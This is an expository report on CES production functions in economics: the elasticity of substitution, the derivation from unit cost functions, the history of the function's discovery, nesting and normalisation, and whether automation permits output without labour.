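# CES production functions and automation: can output be produced without labour?

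## Isoquants, the elasticity of substitution and the CES function

A production function is a formula for the output a firm or an economy can produce from given quantities of inputs. Economists who study automation often use just two inputs, labour and capital. Capital here means machines of every kind, including computers and robots. The constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function is a family of such formulas in which a single number, the elasticity of substitution, describes how far machines can substitute for workers. Kenneth Arrow, Hollis Chenery, Bagicha Minhas and Robert Solow introduced it to economics in 1961, as Biddle recounts in *The Origins of the CES Production Function* (2020), and it is still a standard tool.

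Automation raises the question of whether an economy can produce output with no workers. Every CES function implies a definite answer, so an economist who chooses one may have already chosen the answer. The *Production Theory Guide*, a set of course notes, lists four standard conditions on a production function, one of which is that output is zero whenever either input is missing. Anyone who starts from that list has already ruled out a workerless economy. In *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth* (1956), Solow called an assumption "crucial" if the conclusions depend on it sensitively, and argued that a result resting on a dubious crucial assumption is itself suspect. He was criticising a theory of growth that allowed no substitution between capital and labour.

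In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) studies an economy with artificial general intelligence, which he defines as the knowledge of how to do every kind of human work with enough computing power. He points out that this makes full automation feasible but not necessarily efficient, since the computing power has other uses. Whether output can be produced without labour is therefore a separate question from what happens to hiring and wages, and both questions need some definitions first.

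### Output, marginal products and wages

A first example of a production function is Y = √(KL), where Y is output, K is the quantity of capital and L is the quantity of labour. With 16 machines and 4 workers, output is √64 = 8.

If both inputs double, to 32 machines and 8 workers, output doubles to 16. A production function with this property has constant returns to scale. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2017) describe the idea as cloning a production process along with everything that goes into it. Solow pointed out that the assumption leaves out any scarce resource that nobody can make more of, such as land.

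The marginal product of an input is the extra output per unit added, for a very small addition, with the other input unchanged. In the example, the marginal product is exactly 1 for labour and 1/4 for machines. Adding a whole fifth worker raises output from 8 to about 8.94. An input's marginal product falls as the input becomes more plentiful. With 16 workers and 16 machines, the marginal product of labour is only 1/2.

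Eight machines and 8 workers can also produce 8 units, as can 32 machines and 2 workers. The set of all such combinations is an isoquant, here the curve KL = 64. Its steepness at any point is the marginal rate of substitution, the number of machines needed to replace one worker without losing output, and it equals labour's marginal product divided by capital's. At 16 machines and 4 workers, the rate is 1 ÷ 1/4 = 4. At 32 machines and 2 workers, it is 16. Each successive worker takes more machines to replace, and whether output can be produced without labour depends on how quickly that number rises as labour approaches zero.

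Competition makes each input earn its marginal product. Trammell and Korinek (2023) give the usual reasoning in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*: a rival firm will bid more for an input that earns less than its marginal product, and firms will stop using an input that earns more. If output is the unit of account, the wage w equals labour's marginal product and the rental price of capital r equals capital's. In the example w = 1 and r = 1/4, so w/r = 4, the same as the marginal rate of substitution. Firms that minimise costs always choose a point where the price ratio equals the marginal rate of substitution, because otherwise they could save money by substituting some of one input for the other.

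Four workers at a wage of 1 earn 4 in total, and 16 machines at 1/4 each also earn 4. Together they earn 8, which is the whole of output. Under constant returns, these payments always add up to output. The labour share, wL/Y, is the fraction of income paid as wages, and here it is 4/8, or one half.

### The elasticity of substitution

John Hicks introduced the elasticity of substitution in 1932, and Joan Robinson arrived at it independently in 1933. Hicks wanted a number for how easily one input can take the place of the rest, as the HET Website's *The Elasticity of Substitution* recounts. It is the percentage change in the ratio K/L that goes with a one per cent change in the price ratio w/r, holding output fixed:

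σ = d ln(K/L) / d ln(w/r)

A firm on the isoquant KL = 64 again starts with 16 machines and 4 workers. If the wage rises by one per cent relative to the price of capital, w/r goes from 4 to 4.04. The marginal rate of substitution on this isoquant is K/L, so the firm adjusts until K/L is also 4.04, using about 16.08 machines and 3.98 workers. A one per cent rise in w/r has raised the input ratio by one per cent, so σ = 1. The result is the same from any other starting point on the curve.

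When σ is larger, the isoquant is flatter and firms respond more strongly to prices. σ has no units because it is a ratio of percentage changes. Bergstrom (2015) notes in *Lecture Notes on Elasticity of Substitution* that any elasticity is the same whether quantities are measured in tons or ounces, or prices in dollars or farthings.

By definition, σ need not be constant. Solow (1967), in *Some Recent Developments in the Theory of Production*, noted that it generally varies along an isoquant and can cross 1 without violating the usual assumptions. He saw no reason in principle for it to be constant; economists had studied that case largely for convenience. Hamermesh (1984), in *The Demand for Labor in the Long Run*, suggested replacing the CES function in empirical work with two more flexible forms, the generalized Leontief and the translog, which let σ change with input prices. For most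 purposes, assuming a constant σ is a minor problem of fit. It matters more here because it means extrapolating from how firms substitute today, when workers are plentiful, to the end of the isoquant where there are hardly any.

### The CES function and its special cases

With constant returns to scale, the two-input CES function is

Y = [αK^((σ-1)/σ) + (1-α)L^((σ-1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ-1))

where α, the share parameter, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight on capital. (The next section derives the formula from the cost of producing one unit.) Many papers write ρ for the exponent (σ-1)/σ, and some, Hamermesh's among them, put α on labour instead of capital, so it pays to check before comparing numbers. The marginal rate of substitution works out as

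w/r = ((1-α)/α) × (K/L)^(1/σ)

and this shows directly why σ is constant: a one per cent rise in w/r always goes with a σ per cent rise in K/L.

At σ = 0, neither input can substitute for the other. The formula approaches the smaller of the two inputs, Y = min(K, L), and the isoquant is a right angle. Trammell and Korinek's example is bicycle frames and wheels, since each bicycle needs one frame and two wheels. Ten frames and 30 wheels make ten bicycles, and the ten spare wheels add nothing.

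At σ = 1 the exponent ρ = (σ-1)/σ is zero and the CES formula is undefined, but it has a limit as ρ approaches zero. Taking logarithms gives ln Y = ln(αK^ρ + (1-α)L^ρ)/ρ. The numerator and denominator both go to zero, so Bergstrom applies L'Hôpital's rule, which replaces each with its derivative, and gets the limit α ln K + (1-α) ln L. Undoing the logarithm gives the Cobb-Douglas function, Y = K^α L^(1-α). The Minneapolis Fed's *The CES Production Functions*, a short teaching note, explains that under competition this is the only production function whose income shares do not depend on relative input prices. This property helps explain its popularity, because the American real wage had risen ten- or twentyfold while the rental price of capital and the income shares stayed roughly constant.

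As σ goes to infinity, the inputs become perfect substitutes and the function becomes Y = αK + (1-α)L. The isoquants are straight lines, so a machine replaces the same amount of labour however many workers there are.

Three functions between these extremes will serve as a running example. All of them set α = 1/2:

- σ = 1/2: Y = 2KL/(K+L)
- σ = 1: Y = √(KL)
- σ = 2: Y = (½√K + ½√L)²

Bergstrom observes that CES functions are weighted averages of their inputs, which is a helpful way to see what σ does. The function for σ = 1/2 is the harmonic mean of K and L, the one that gives average speed for a round trip at two different speeds. For σ = 1 it is the geometric mean. For σ = 2 it is less familiar: average the square roots, then square the result. If K and L are equal, every one of these averages returns the same number, and σ makes no difference to output. It begins to matter when the inputs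 are out of balance, as with 16 machines and 4 workers:

| σ | Output Y | Wage w | Rental price r | w/r | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 6.4 | 1.28 | 0.08 | 16 | 80% |
| 1 | 8 | 1 | 0.25 | 4 | 50% |
| 2 | 9 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 2 | 33% |

With the same inputs, output would be 4 under fixed proportions and 10 if the inputs were perfect substitutes. The higher σ is, the less output an economy loses by having many machines and few workers, and the smaller the workers' share of its income.

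The table also shows that α is not capital's share of income. In every row α is 1/2, while capital's share ranges from 20 to 67 per cent. The two are equal for Cobb-Douglas and, in this example, whenever K = L. But whether K equals L depends on what counts as one machine. If we count machines in pairs, the σ = 2 function describes the same technology with α at about 0.59 and a constant of about 1.46 in front. An argument that holds α fixed while changing σ therefore depends on the choice of units.

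### Gross complements and gross substitutes

Economists call two inputs gross complements when σ is below 1 and gross substitutes when σ is above 1. The dividing line is 1 because the effect of a relative price change on relative spending changes sign there. In Solow's example, σ is 2, so if the price of one input falls by one per cent relative to the other, firms raise the ratio in which they use it by two per cent, and relative spending on it rises by about one per cent. If σ were 1/2, the ratio would rise by only half a per cent and relative spending would fall. Trammell and Korinek give food as an everyday example of low substitutability. When food was scarce, people spent a larger share of their incomes on it. Factory goods, by contrast, were easy to substitute for handmade goods, and people spent more of their incomes on factory goods as they became plentiful.

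The word "gross" has a more specific meaning in labour economics. When capital becomes more expensive, firms replace some of it with labour, but they also face higher costs, charge more and sell less, which reduces their demand for labour. In the UC Davis teaching slides *Gross Substitutes/Complements*, the inputs are gross substitutes if the net effect is to raise labour demand, and gross complements if it is to lower it. Hamermesh's formula for the net change in labour demand after a one per cent rise in the price of capital is (1-s)(σ-η) per cent, where s is the labour share and η is the elasticity of demand for the product. The dividing line is therefore σ = η, which is the same as σ = 1 only if customers spend the same total amount whatever the price (η = 1). From here on, this report uses "gross substitutes" to mean that σ is above 1 and "gross complements" to mean that it is below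 1.

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) uses several CES functions nested inside one another. Whether automation raises or lowers the labour share in the model depends on whether the relevant elasticity of substitution exceeds 1, and the paper calls that value empirically contested. It also raises an older objection that adding an economy's different machines into one quantity K may not make sense, in which case there may be no stable σ to find.

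"Substitutes" is a misleading word in one respect. It suggests that more machines must make workers less valuable, and with two inputs and constant returns this is false for every finite σ. Hamermesh gives an equivalent definition of the elasticity, σ = F_L F_K / (Y F_LK), where F_L and F_K are the marginal products and F_LK is the amount by which one more unit of capital raises the marginal product of labour. Rearranged under competition, it becomes

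F_LK = wr/(σY)

The right-hand side is positive as long as σ is finite. A high σ makes the benefit to workers small, and only perfect substitution removes it. In the σ = 2 example with 4 workers, increasing the number of machines from 16 to 64 raises output from 9 to 25 and the wage from 0.75 to 1.25. Workers earn more, even though the labour share falls from 33 to 20 per cent.

In a February 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Trammell uses nearly the same function, (√(AK) + √(BL))², where A and B represent technology that makes capital and labour, respectively, more productive. When A and B both equal 1, this function gives four times the output of the σ = 2 function here. He chose it because it allows production without labour while wages still rise as capital accumulates, a combination that many people intuitively think is impossible.

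The result that more capital always raises the wage depends on there being only two inputs. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) separates AI capital from ordinary physical capital and uses σ for the elasticity of substitution between AI capital and labour. As in the two-input case, more AI capital lowers the labour share when σ exceeds 1. But it can now lower the wage too, because AI capital and workers both need physical capital and must share a given stock of it. In the paper's calibration, more AI capital lowers the wage only when σ exceeds about 3.03, so at σ = 2 it lowers the labour share but raises the wage.

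## Deriving the CES function from a unit cost function

The CES formula follows from requiring that K/L respond to w/r with the same elasticity everywhere, together with constant returns and firms that minimise their costs. The shortest proof starts from the cost of producing one unit of output. The cost function is also useful later, because its behaviour at very high wages shows whether output can be produced without labour.

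### What a cost function contains

The unit cost function c(r, w) gives the lowest cost of producing one unit of output when a machine rents for r and a worker earns w. If the cheapest method uses k machines and l workers per unit, then c = rk + wl. Under constant returns, the unit cost determines the cost of any quantity of output, since a hundred units cost a hundred times as much as one.

In the example Y = √(KL), with r = 1/4 and w = 1, firms use 16 machines and 4 workers to make 8 units. That is 2 machines and half a worker per unit, so the unit cost is 1/4 × 2 + 1 × 1/2 = 1.

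*Conjugate Duality and CES Technology/Preferences* (Rutherford, 2019) lists the properties of the least cost of reaching a given level of a consumer's well-being, and a firm's costs share them. Cost never falls when a price rises. It is homogeneous of degree one, so doubling both prices doubles it, because the cheapest method stays the cheapest. It is also concave, so each further rise in the wage adds less to cost than the one before. If the wage in the example doubles to 2, the firm would pay 1.5 per unit if it kept its old method, but only 1.41 if it switched to about 2.83 machines and 0.35 workers.

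The isoquant can be derived from the cost function and vice versa, which economists call duality. At prices r = 1/4 and w = 1, the lowest unit cost is 1, so no combination with k/4 + l below 1 can produce a unit. This rules out every combination below the line k/4 + l = 1. Every other price ratio rules out the combinations below a different line. The combinations that remain can produce at least one unit, and the lower edge of this set is the isoquant. Any increasing, concave function of the input prices that is homogeneous of degree one is the cost function of some convex isoquant.

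The reconstruction is exact only if the isoquant is convex, meaning bowed towards the origin with no dents. A factory might make one unit with 1 machine and 4 workers, with 4 machines and 1 worker, or with a half-automated design that needs 3 of each. If machines and workers each cost 1, these methods cost 5, 5 and 6. The half-automated design isn't the cheapest at any other prices either, so the cost function doesn't show that it needs 3 of each. Costs would be the same if it needed 2.5 of each. Russell (2022), in *Elasticities of Substitution*, points out that the cost function is concave in prices whether or not the isoquant is convex.

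Little is lost in this case, because under constant returns the firm can make half its output by each of the two good methods. It then needs an average of 2.5 machines and 2.5 workers per unit.

### Shephard's lemma

The slope of the cost function gives the firm's demand for inputs. This result is Shephard's lemma:

∂c/∂r = k and ∂c/∂w = l

By Shephard's lemma, if a unit of output takes half a worker, a small rise in the wage raises unit cost by half the amount of the rise, even when the firm can change its methods in response.

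To see why, differentiate c = rk + wl with respect to w, allowing k and l to change:

∂c/∂w = l + (r ∂k/∂w + w ∂l/∂w)

The bracket is the change in cost, at given prices, from moving slightly along the isoquant. At the cheapest point the marginal rate of substitution equals w/r, so the extra machines cost exactly as much as the saved wages, and the bracket is zero. In the example, if the wage rises from 1 to 1.01, the old method costs 1.005 and the new cheapest method costs about 1.004988, so switching saves roughly one part in 80,000. When the wage doubled, switching saved almost 6 per cent.

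The lemma also has a useful form in percentages. Multiplying its second equation by w/c gives

∂ln c/∂ln w = wl/c

so a one per cent rise in the wage raises unit cost by labour's share of cost, in per cent. Anyone who knows that share at every price ratio can add up the small changes and recover the whole cost function.

### From a constant elasticity to the CES formula

If σ is the same everywhere, integrating its definition gives K/L = a(w/r)^σ, where a is a positive constant. Multiplying both sides by r/w turns the ratio of quantities into a ratio of spending:

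rk/(wl) = a(w/r)^(σ-1)

Labour's share of cost is therefore

wl/c = 1/(1 + a(w/r)^(σ-1))

Set r = 1 for the moment and suppose that σ is not 1. Shephard's lemma then gives

d ln c/d ln w = 1/(1 + aw^(σ-1)) = w^(1-σ)/(a + w^(1-σ))

Apart from a factor of 1-σ, the numerator on the right is the derivative of the denominator with respect to ln w. So the integral is a logarithm:

ln c = ln(a + w^(1-σ))/(1-σ) + constant

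Writing b for the exponential of the constant gives c(1, w) = b[a + w^(1-σ)]^(1/(1-σ)). Homogeneity brings r back, because c(r, w) = r × c(1, w/r):

c(r, w) = b[ar^(1-σ) + w^(1-σ)]^(1/(1-σ))

Two constants are left. The first is only a matter of notation: α is defined by a = (α/(1-α))^σ. The second depends on the unit of output. If the unit is what one machine and one worker produce together, b equals (1-α)^(σ/(1-σ)) and the cost function becomes

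c(r, w) = [α^σ r^(1-σ) + (1-α)^σ w^(1-σ)]^(1/(1-σ))

The next step is to find what a unit of output requires. Differentiating with respect to r gives α^σ r^(-σ) times the square bracket raised to the power σ/(1-σ), and the bracket raised to that power is c^σ. The same calculation works for w. By Shephard's lemma,

k = (αc/r)^σ and l = ((1-α)c/w)^σ

These can be solved for the prices: r = αc k^(-1/σ) and w = (1-α)c l^(-1/σ). Substituting both into rk + wl = c and dividing by c removes every price:

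αk^((σ-1)/σ) + (1-α)l^((σ-1)/σ) = 1

This is the unit isoquant. To make Y units, a firm needs K = Yk machines and L = Yl workers. Replacing k by K/Y and l by L/Y and solving for Y gives

Y = [αK^((σ-1)/σ) + (1-α)L^((σ-1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ-1))

which is the CES function.

At σ = 1 the integration divides by zero, but the case is easier, because labour's share of cost is 1/(1+a) whatever the prices. With a = α/(1-α) the share is 1-α, so ln c = α ln r + (1-α) ln w plus a constant. With the same unit of output,

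c(r, w) = (r/α)^α (w/(1-α))^(1-α)

which is the Cobb-Douglas cost function. L'Hôpital's rule gives the same answer as the limit of the general formula.

For the running example, where α = 1/2, the cost functions are short enough to check by hand against the wages and rental prices found earlier for 16 machines and 4 workers:

| σ | Unit cost c(r, w) | r | w | Machines per unit | Workers per unit |
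|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | ½(√r + √w)² | 0.08 | 1.28 | 2.5 | 0.625 |
| 1 | 2√(rw) | 0.25 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 4rw/(r+w) | 0.375 | 0.75 | 1.78 | 0.44 |

The unit cost is 1 in every row because output is the unit of account and competition removes profit. Multiplying the last two columns by the outputs of 6.4, 8 and 9 gives back 16 machines and 4 workers in each row.

For σ = 2, c is twice the harmonic mean of the two prices, and the harmonic mean was the production function for σ = 1/2. For σ = 1/2, c is twice the average that served as the production function for σ = 2. Lau (2017), in *Professor Kenneth J. Arrow and the Theory of Production*, notes that the CES cost function always has the same algebraic form as the production function. Burmistrova and Lobanov (2018), in *The Allen–Uzawa elasticity of substitution for nonhomogeneous production functions*, prove more generally that,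 with two inputs, treating the prices in the cost function as inputs gives an elasticity of substitution of 1/σ between them. The case σ = 0 shows why. One machine and one worker make one unit whatever the prices, so the cost function is c = r + w, which is linear, while the isoquant has a right angle. Firms that substitute easily have flatter isoquants, but their cost functions are more curved because they can move away from whichever input has become expensive.

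Each step of the derivation follows necessarily from the one before, so the CES function is the only function with constant returns and a constant σ. Chen (2012), in *Classification of h-homogeneous production functions with constant elasticity of substitution*, reports that Losonczi extended the two-input result in 2010 to homogeneous functions of any degree, for which doubling the inputs might triple output. Lau observes that without homogeneity, the share parameter, and even σ, can change with the level of output while σ stays constant along each isoquant.

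In 1936, Abram Bergson proved a theorem that gives the same formula without using elasticities. Growiec (2017), in *Factor-specific technology choice*, states it for homothetic functions, whose isoquants are all scaled copies of one another. If such a function is also a sum of separate terms, one for each input, or an increasing transformation of such a sum, it must be Cobb-Douglas or CES.

### How Arrow, Chenery, Minhas and Solow found it

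Arrow, Chenery, Minhas and Solow started from a pattern in data on wages and productivity rather than assuming a constant elasticity. Roskamp (1977) describes the procedure in *A Generalized Production Function and its Special Cases*. For each of 24 manufacturing industries in 19 countries, they regressed the logarithm of value added (roughly sales minus purchased materials) per worker on the logarithm of the wage. The correlation was highly significant in every industry.

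The two production functions then in common use each imply a specific slope for these lines. With fixed proportions, a worker produces the same amount whatever the wage, so the slope should be 0. With Cobb-Douglas, the wage is a fixed fraction of output per worker, so the slope should be 1. Nerlove (1967), in *Recent Empirical Studies of the CES and Related Production Functions*, tabulates the estimates, which came from manufacturing censuses taken between 1950 and 1955 and range from 0.72 for dairy products to 1.01 for nonferrous metals. Twenty-two of the 24 are below 1, ten of them by at least two standard errors. When Murata and Arrow repeated the analysis with United Nations and International Labour Organization data for 1953–56 and 1957–59, differences in wages accounted for between 77 and 96 per cent of the variation in productivity, depending on the industry and period.

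Under constant returns and competition, the slope is σ, which follows from the input requirements derived above. When output is the unit of account, c = 1 and l = ((1-α)/w)^σ. Output per worker is 1/l, or (w/(1-α))^σ, so its logarithm is linear in the logarithm of the wage, with slope σ. The four economists had to start from this linear relationship and derive the unknown production function.

Write y for output per worker and x for machines per worker. Under constant returns y depends only on x, and the wage is what remains of a worker's output after paying for the machines: w = y - x(dy/dx). If the fitted line is y = mw^σ, with m a constant, then

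y = m(y - x dy/dx)^σ

This is a differential equation for y. Solving it for the derivative gives

x dy/dx = y - (y/m)^(1/σ)

The second term makes this awkward, but the substitution u = y^ρ, with ρ = (σ-1)/σ as before, turns it into a linear equation:

x du/dx = ρ(u - m^(-1/σ))

The solution is u = m^(-1/σ) + nx^ρ, where n is a constant of integration. Multiplying by L^ρ gives

Y^ρ = nK^ρ + m^(-1/σ)L^ρ

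which is again the CES function, apart from the choice of units that makes the weights add up to 1. The regression supplies σ and the weight on labour, but it contains no information about machines, so the weight on capital, n, has to come from other data.

The derivation depends on assuming that the 19 countries all had the same production function and differed only in wages and machines per worker. Nerlove reports that when Fuchs re-ran the regressions in 1963 with a separate intercept for the more developed countries, more than half of the elasticities came out above 1. Roskamp relaxed two other assumptions, that workers earn their marginal product and that firms have fully adjusted their machinery to current wages, and obtained a wider family of functions that includes the CES function as a special case.

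Biddle, who used archival sources to reconstruct how the four worked together, presents the function as an example of multiple simultaneous discovery. Lau reports that two of the four, Arrow and Solow, derived the formula independently of each other. Solow had already used it in his 1956 growth paper, and Trevor Swan used it the same year. Nerlove adds that Whitaker traced it to a 1954 paper by Dickinson, and that Brown and de Cani had a good claim to have derived it independently. He thought it safe to credit the 1961 paper with popularising it in English. A volume from a *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning* also credits Pitchford. Mathematicians knew the formula earlier, and Russell notes that Hardy, Littlewood and Pólya called it the mean value of order ρ in their 1934 book on inequalities.

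### Three or more inputs

Many questions about automation require a model with more than two inputs. Such a model might distinguish robots from other machinery, or workers whom machines replace from workers who design and maintain the machines. Each pair of inputs then has an elasticity of substitution, and economists disagree on how to define it.

The most common definition is Allen's, from 1938. It is simplest in terms of the unit cost function, a form due to Hirofumi Uzawa (1962):

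σ_ij = c × c_ij / (c_i × c_j)

Here c_i and c_j are the derivatives of unit cost with respect to the prices of inputs i and j, and c_ij is the second derivative with respect to both. By Shephard's lemma, c_i is the amount of input i used per unit of output, so c_ij measures how much that amount changes when input j becomes more expensive. The HET Website gives an equivalent form, which is the percentage change in the use of input i when the price of input j rises by one per cent, divided by input j's share of cost. If a one per cent rise in drivers' wages raises the use of machines by 0.6 per cent, and drivers account for 30 per cent of costs, the elasticity between them is 2. Uzawa obtained his formula for functions with constant returns, and Burmistrova and Lobanov proved that it holds more generally.

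With two inputs, the Allen elasticity is σ, which is never negative. With three or more, it can be negative. If drivers' wages rise and firms run fewer lorries as a result, they may also need less lorry-repair equipment, which makes drivers and repair equipment complements.

Allen's definition keeps the prices of all other inputs fixed. Daniel McFadden's direct elasticity keeps their quantities fixed, and his shadow elasticity keeps their prices and the unit cost fixed. According to Solow, Allen's definition suits a single firm or small industry, which faces given input prices. In a whole economy with full employment, he explains, the total quantities of inputs are more likely to be given. Michio Morishima proposed another definition in 1967, under which the elasticity between robots and workers can differ from the elasticity between workers and robots. Russell wonders whether all these concepts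 of the elasticity of substitution still represent distinct ideas.

Uzawa (1962) and McFadden (1963) showed that there are hardly any production functions in which each pair of inputs has its own constant elasticity of substitution. The obvious extension of the CES formula, which adds a term inside the bracket for each additional input, gives every pair the same σ. Under Allen's definition of the elasticity, Uzawa found that pairs can have different constant elasticities only if the inputs fall into groups. All pairs within a group share one elasticity, which can differ from group to group, and inputs from different groups have an elasticity of exactly 1. The production function is then a Cobb-Douglas combination of CES functions.

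With three inputs, this means that either all three elasticities are equal or at least two of them are 1. Therefore, no function can have an elasticity of 2 between machines and routine workers and an elasticity of 1/2 between machines and specialists at every set of prices.

McFadden's result for the direct elasticity reverses the structure. Inputs in the same group have an elasticity of 1 and must receive equal shares of income, and all pairs of inputs from different groups have the same elasticity. Russell summarises the function as a CES or Cobb-Douglas combination of Cobb-Douglas functions. Solow reports that the shadow elasticity allows the same limited choice of functions, and he called the results of the whole search "discouraging". Mukerji required only that the ratios between elasticities be constant, but none of the functions this adds has constant returns to scale.

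Modellers usually get round the problem by nesting one CES function inside another. Suppose machines and routine workers combine with an elasticity of 2 into a bundle, "routine work", and the bundle combines with specialists with an elasticity of 1/2. The unit cost function follows the same two steps. An inner CES cost function turns the machine price and the routine wage into a price for routine work. An outer one then combines this price with the specialists' wage. The Allen elasticity between specialists and either of the other inputs is 1/2 at all prices. Between machines and routine workers it is

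1/2 + (2 - 1/2)/(share of the bundle in total cost)

The Allen elasticity between inputs within the bundle is 3 if the bundle accounts for 60 per cent of costs and 2.5 if it accounts for 75 per cent. Because this elasticity varies, it does not contradict Uzawa's theorem. Each layer has a constant elasticity, but not every pair of inputs has a constant Allen elasticity.

Nesting has a technical advantage over more flexible formulas such as the translog and the generalized Leontief. Each layer is increasing and concave in prices, so the whole cost function is too, at any prices. The flexible forms can lose these properties outside a limited range. *A Comparison of the Performance of Flexible Functional Forms* summarises the evidence, including an early test in which Reister and Edmonds replaced a CES function in a simple equilibrium model with a translog. The two versions behaved very differently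 away from the prices and quantities used to set them up.

The drawback of nesting is that the modeller must decide which inputs to group together. Grouping machines with specialists instead of routine workers gives a different model, even with the same two elasticities.

### Comparing functions with different elasticities

If we compare an economy where σ is 1/2 with one where it is 2 by changing σ and leaving α alone, the result depends on how we count machines, as the σ = 2 example showed.

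Rutherford's calibration formula shows where the problem comes from. Suppose we observe an economy with K₀ machines, L₀ workers, output Y₀, a rental price r₀ and a unit cost c₀. For the CES function to fit these observations, the weight on capital must be

(r₀/c₀) × (K₀/Y₀)^(1/σ)

The elasticity σ appears in the exponent, so the weight must normally change with σ for the function to keep fitting the same economy. Raising σ while holding the weight fixed therefore changes both how easily machines replace workers and which economy the comparison starts from.

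Olivier de La Grandville, and later Rainer Klump with several co-authors, addressed this by normalising the function. They choose a baseline point and require every function in the comparison to pass through it with the same marginal rate of substitution. Rutherford calls the result the calibrated share form:

Y = Y₀[θ(K/K₀)^ρ + (1-θ)(L/L₀)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where θ is capital's share of income at the baseline. Unlike α, θ is something an economist can look up. K/K₀ has no units, so it makes no difference whether we count machines singly or in pairs. At the baseline, output, the wage and the income shares are the same for every σ.

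The running example is already normalised in this sense, at any point where K = L, with θ = 1/2. Sixteen machines and 4 workers are some distance from that baseline, which is why output there varied from 6.4 to 9. Suppose instead that the economy we observe is the Cobb-Douglas one with 16 machines and 4 workers, producing 8 units and paying half its income to labour. To fit it, α has to be 4/5 for σ = 1/2, 1/2 for σ = 1 and 1/3 for σ = 2, and the first and last functions also need constants in front of 0.8 and 1.125. If the number of machines then rises to 64, the choice of baseline makes a large difference:

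| σ | Output, baseline K = L | Labour share | Output, baseline K = 16, L = 4 | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 7.5 | 94% | 12.8 | 80% |
| 1 | 16 | 50% | 16 | 50% |
| 2 | 25 | 20% | 18 | 33% |

Raising σ from 1/2 to 2 more than triples output with the first baseline and adds about 40 per cent with the second. Both comparisons are correct, but they are about different economies, so the size of the effect of a higher σ depends on the baseline.

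The same form works for costs, and there it needs only baseline shares, σ and the changes in prices. Rutherford's example is a consumer, Thomas, who spends 30 per cent of his income on rent in Ann Arbor and has a job offer in Zürich, where pay is 50 per cent higher and rents are three times as high. His present way of life would cost 60 per cent more there. But he could live in a smaller flat and spend more on other things, so his cost of living rises by a factor of

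(0.7 + 0.3 × 3^(1-σ))^(1/(1-σ))

This equals 1.5 when σ is about 0.44. He should take the job if his elasticity is higher than that and stay if it is lower.

Since normalised functions share a point and a slope, they differ very little near the baseline. Nerlove reports a calculation by Nelson (1965) for the United States between 1947 and 1960, when capital grew about 3 per cent a year faster than the labour force. With labour's share at two thirds, an elasticity of 1/2 instead of 1 lowers annual growth by only a hundredth of a percentage point. Nelson concluded that the CES function added little to Cobb-Douglas for studying growth over short periods. But the effect increases with the square of the difference between capital and labour growth. Nerlove replied that σ can matter much more over long periods or when capital grows much faster than labour.

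## Whether output is possible without labour: the isoquant at the axes

CES functions that are almost identical near a baseline can differ in whether they allow output without workers. Machines can produce output on their own if σ is above 1, but not if it is 1 or less. Even when a firm could produce without workers, under a CES function it still hires some as long as σ is finite.

### Four isoquants

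In the running example, setting Y = 1 and solving for K gives the number of machines needed to make one unit with L workers:

- σ = 1/2: K = L/(2L-1)
- σ = 1: K = 1/L
- σ = 2: K = (2-√L)²
- σ infinite: K = 2-L

All four curves pass through the point with one machine and one worker, and they separate as the number of workers falls:

| Workers per unit | Machines, σ = 1/2 | Machines, σ = 1 | Machines, σ = 2 | Machines, σ infinite |
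|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 1.67 | 1.50 | 1.40 |
| 0.25 | impossible | 4 | 2.25 | 1.75 |
| 0.01 | impossible | 100 | 3.61 | 1.99 |
| 0 | impossible | impossible | 4 | 2 |

For σ = 1/2, one unit of output requires either 25.5 machines and 0.51 workers, or 250.5 machines and 0.501 workers, or another combination on the same isoquant. The isoquant approaches its asymptote, L = 1/2, but never reaches it, so L workers cannot produce more than 2L units, however many machines they have. Four workers make 6.4 units with 16 machines and just under 8 with a million.

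For σ = 1, each halving of labour doubles the number of machines needed to produce the same output. That output can be produced with any positive amount of labour, so the isoquant's asymptote is the axis where labour is zero.

When σ = 2, the isoquant meets the axis at K = 4, and output without workers is K/4. Solow remarked in 1956 that, unlike Cobb-Douglas, this family of functions allows production with only one input. When σ is infinite, the isoquant is a straight line that meets the axis at K = 2.

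The general formulas come from setting L = 0, or letting K rise without limit, in the CES function. If σ is above 1, output without labour is

Y = α^(σ/(σ-1)) × K

so one unit takes α^(-σ/(σ-1)) machines. If σ is below 1, the exponent on K is negative, and the machines' term vanishes as K grows. Output then approaches

Y = (1-α)^(-σ/(1-σ)) × L

and every unit takes more than (1-α)^(σ/(1-σ)) workers.

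With α = 1/2 and σ = 1.1, making a unit of output takes 2,048 machines without labour, or one machine and one worker together. With σ = 0.9, labour is indispensable, but a unit needs only about a five-hundredth of a worker. Whether machines can produce alone therefore depends on whether σ is above or below 1, but when σ is close to 1, the quantities on either side are not very different in practice.

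The dividing line is σ = 1 because of how quickly the marginal rate of substitution rises as L falls. Along the isoquant for σ = 2, the rate is 2/√L - 1, which is 1 machine per worker at L = 1, 19 at L = 0.01 and 199 at L = 0.0001. The rate has no upper limit, but there are fewer and fewer workers left to replace. Integrating it from L = 0 to L = 1 shows that 3 machines replace all the labour, which makes 4 with the machine already in use at L = 1. For σ = 1 the rate is 1/L², and the same integral is infinite. More generally, if K stays finite near the axis, the rate rises like L^(-1/σ), and its integral down to L = 0 is finite only if σ is above 1.

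The two inputs enter the CES formula in the same way, so σ = 2 also implies that four workers can make a unit with no machines. This may be true of haircuts but hardly of steel. Anyone who uses a CES function with σ above 1 to describe an economy without workers must also accept that output is possible without machines.

### Essential inputs and limits to output

Economists call an input essential if output is zero without it, however much there is of the others. "Labour is essential" and "output is feasible without labour" are therefore opposites. Whether a fixed amount of labour caps output is a separate question. So is whether firms hire labour, which depends on prices as well as technology.

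| σ | Is labour essential? | Most that L workers can produce | When do firms hire workers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | yes | just under 2L | at every wage |
| 1 | yes | no limit | at every wage |
| 2 | no | no limit | at every wage |
| infinite | no | no limit | only if w is no higher than r |

The Cobb-Douglas case most often causes confusion. With 4 workers, output is 2√K, which is 2,000 for a million machines and 20,000 for a hundred million. Output can grow without limit as machines are added, but it drops to zero if the 4 workers leave. So the claim that labour is essential does not imply that a shortage of workers will stop growth.

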